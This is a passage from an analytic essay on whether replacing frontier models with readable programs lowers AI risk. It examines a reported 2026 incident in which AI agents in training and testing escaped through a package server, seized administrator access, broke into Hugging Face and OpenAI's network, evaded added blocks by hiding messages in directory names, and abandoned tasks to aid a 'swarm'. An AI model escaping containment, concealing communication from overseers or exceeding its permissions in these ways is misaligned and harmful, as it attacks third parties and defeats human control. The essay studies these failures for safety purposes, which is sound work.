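The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real case we can use to examine where substitution would have had an effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report trace the problem to training. The table mentions Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What agents did |
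|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Training | Tried to reach the internet through Artifactory because a task depended on blocked web pages |
| By 26 May | Training | Succeeded in reaching the internet through Artifactory |
| 26 June | Testing | Gained administrator access to Artifactory |
| 10–13 July | Testing | Found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Testing | Attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained control of a cluster |

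According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model in the attack was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but within the same evaluations. METR also found that the attack happened during runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. If every bank and hospital had replaced its chatbots with readable programs, OpenAI could still have run the same test with the same result.

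Widespread substitution might prevent later incidents by reducing demand for frontier models, and therefore the money available to build them. But revenue from the models' most valuable uses could still fund their development, especially if those uses are the coding and research tasks that artifacts can't take over.

The breach also counts against Drexler's view that basic research can safely run with little supervision. The agents were part of research and testing, and they still damaged another company's security. Drexler also argued that optimised components working on bounded tasks would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The ExploitGym tasks were bounded, yet some agents stopped their own tasks to help what they called a "swarm".

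In Drexler's defence, he assumed tight limits on time and computing power, while the agents behind the breach used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. He also warned that interacting services might together behave like an agent. Many of the agents also had no legitimate way to succeed. 93% of the tasks they discussed on their message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

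Ordinary software around the model didn't contain it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked known weaknesses in Artifactory and restricted the requests agents could send. By 8 July, agents were passing messages in directory names and had found another way to the internet. A readable rule can correctly describe the attack its author had in mind and still miss others, which these agents were unusually good at finding.

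OpenAI reports that the software and instructions it uses around ChatGPT can make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. But both measures apply during testing, which is when the attack happened.

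The Hugging Face case shows that replacing frontier models with artifacts in public products wouldn't block one important route to catastrophe, but not where the next incident will start. A terrorist could use a public model to design a pathogen, for example. Restricting public access might prevent that, and artifacts could reduce what users lose from the restriction.

### Smaller benefits, and how to detect them

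Replacing frontier models in some uses could still leave opaque models with authority in fewer places. A city might use a model to schedule repairs, approve payments and control traffic lights. If fixed programs did all three, a fault or a hidden goal in the model would have fewer ways to cause harm. An auditor could check whether the model can take fewer actions without human approval after the change. Building more artifacts would not be evidence of lower risk if the model kept the same permissions.

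Artifacts might also improve audits. A fair test would give two groups of auditors systems that do the same job, one run by an LLM and the other by a readable program. Researchers would plant equally serious faults in both, including some that appear only in rare situations, and count how many each group found per hour. They should also record how much worse the program performs than the LLM, since a system that is easier to audit but fails twice as often may not be safer.

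Dependence on frontier models is harder to measure, but METR's investigation illustrates the problem of relying on AI to find out what AI did. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so it delegated much of the work to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. It estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. Regular expressions took over part of the sorting, but not the interpretation of what the agents in the transcripts were trying to do.

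An organisation could test its dependence on frontier models by switching them off for a week and recording which essential jobs continued. It could repeat the exercise every year, with some jobs moved to artifacts and others left as they were for comparison. The exercise should include a change that the artifacts weren't built for, such as a new kind of spam or a new tax rule. Otherwise the organisation might pass because its old programs were still running, even though nobody there could update them without the models.
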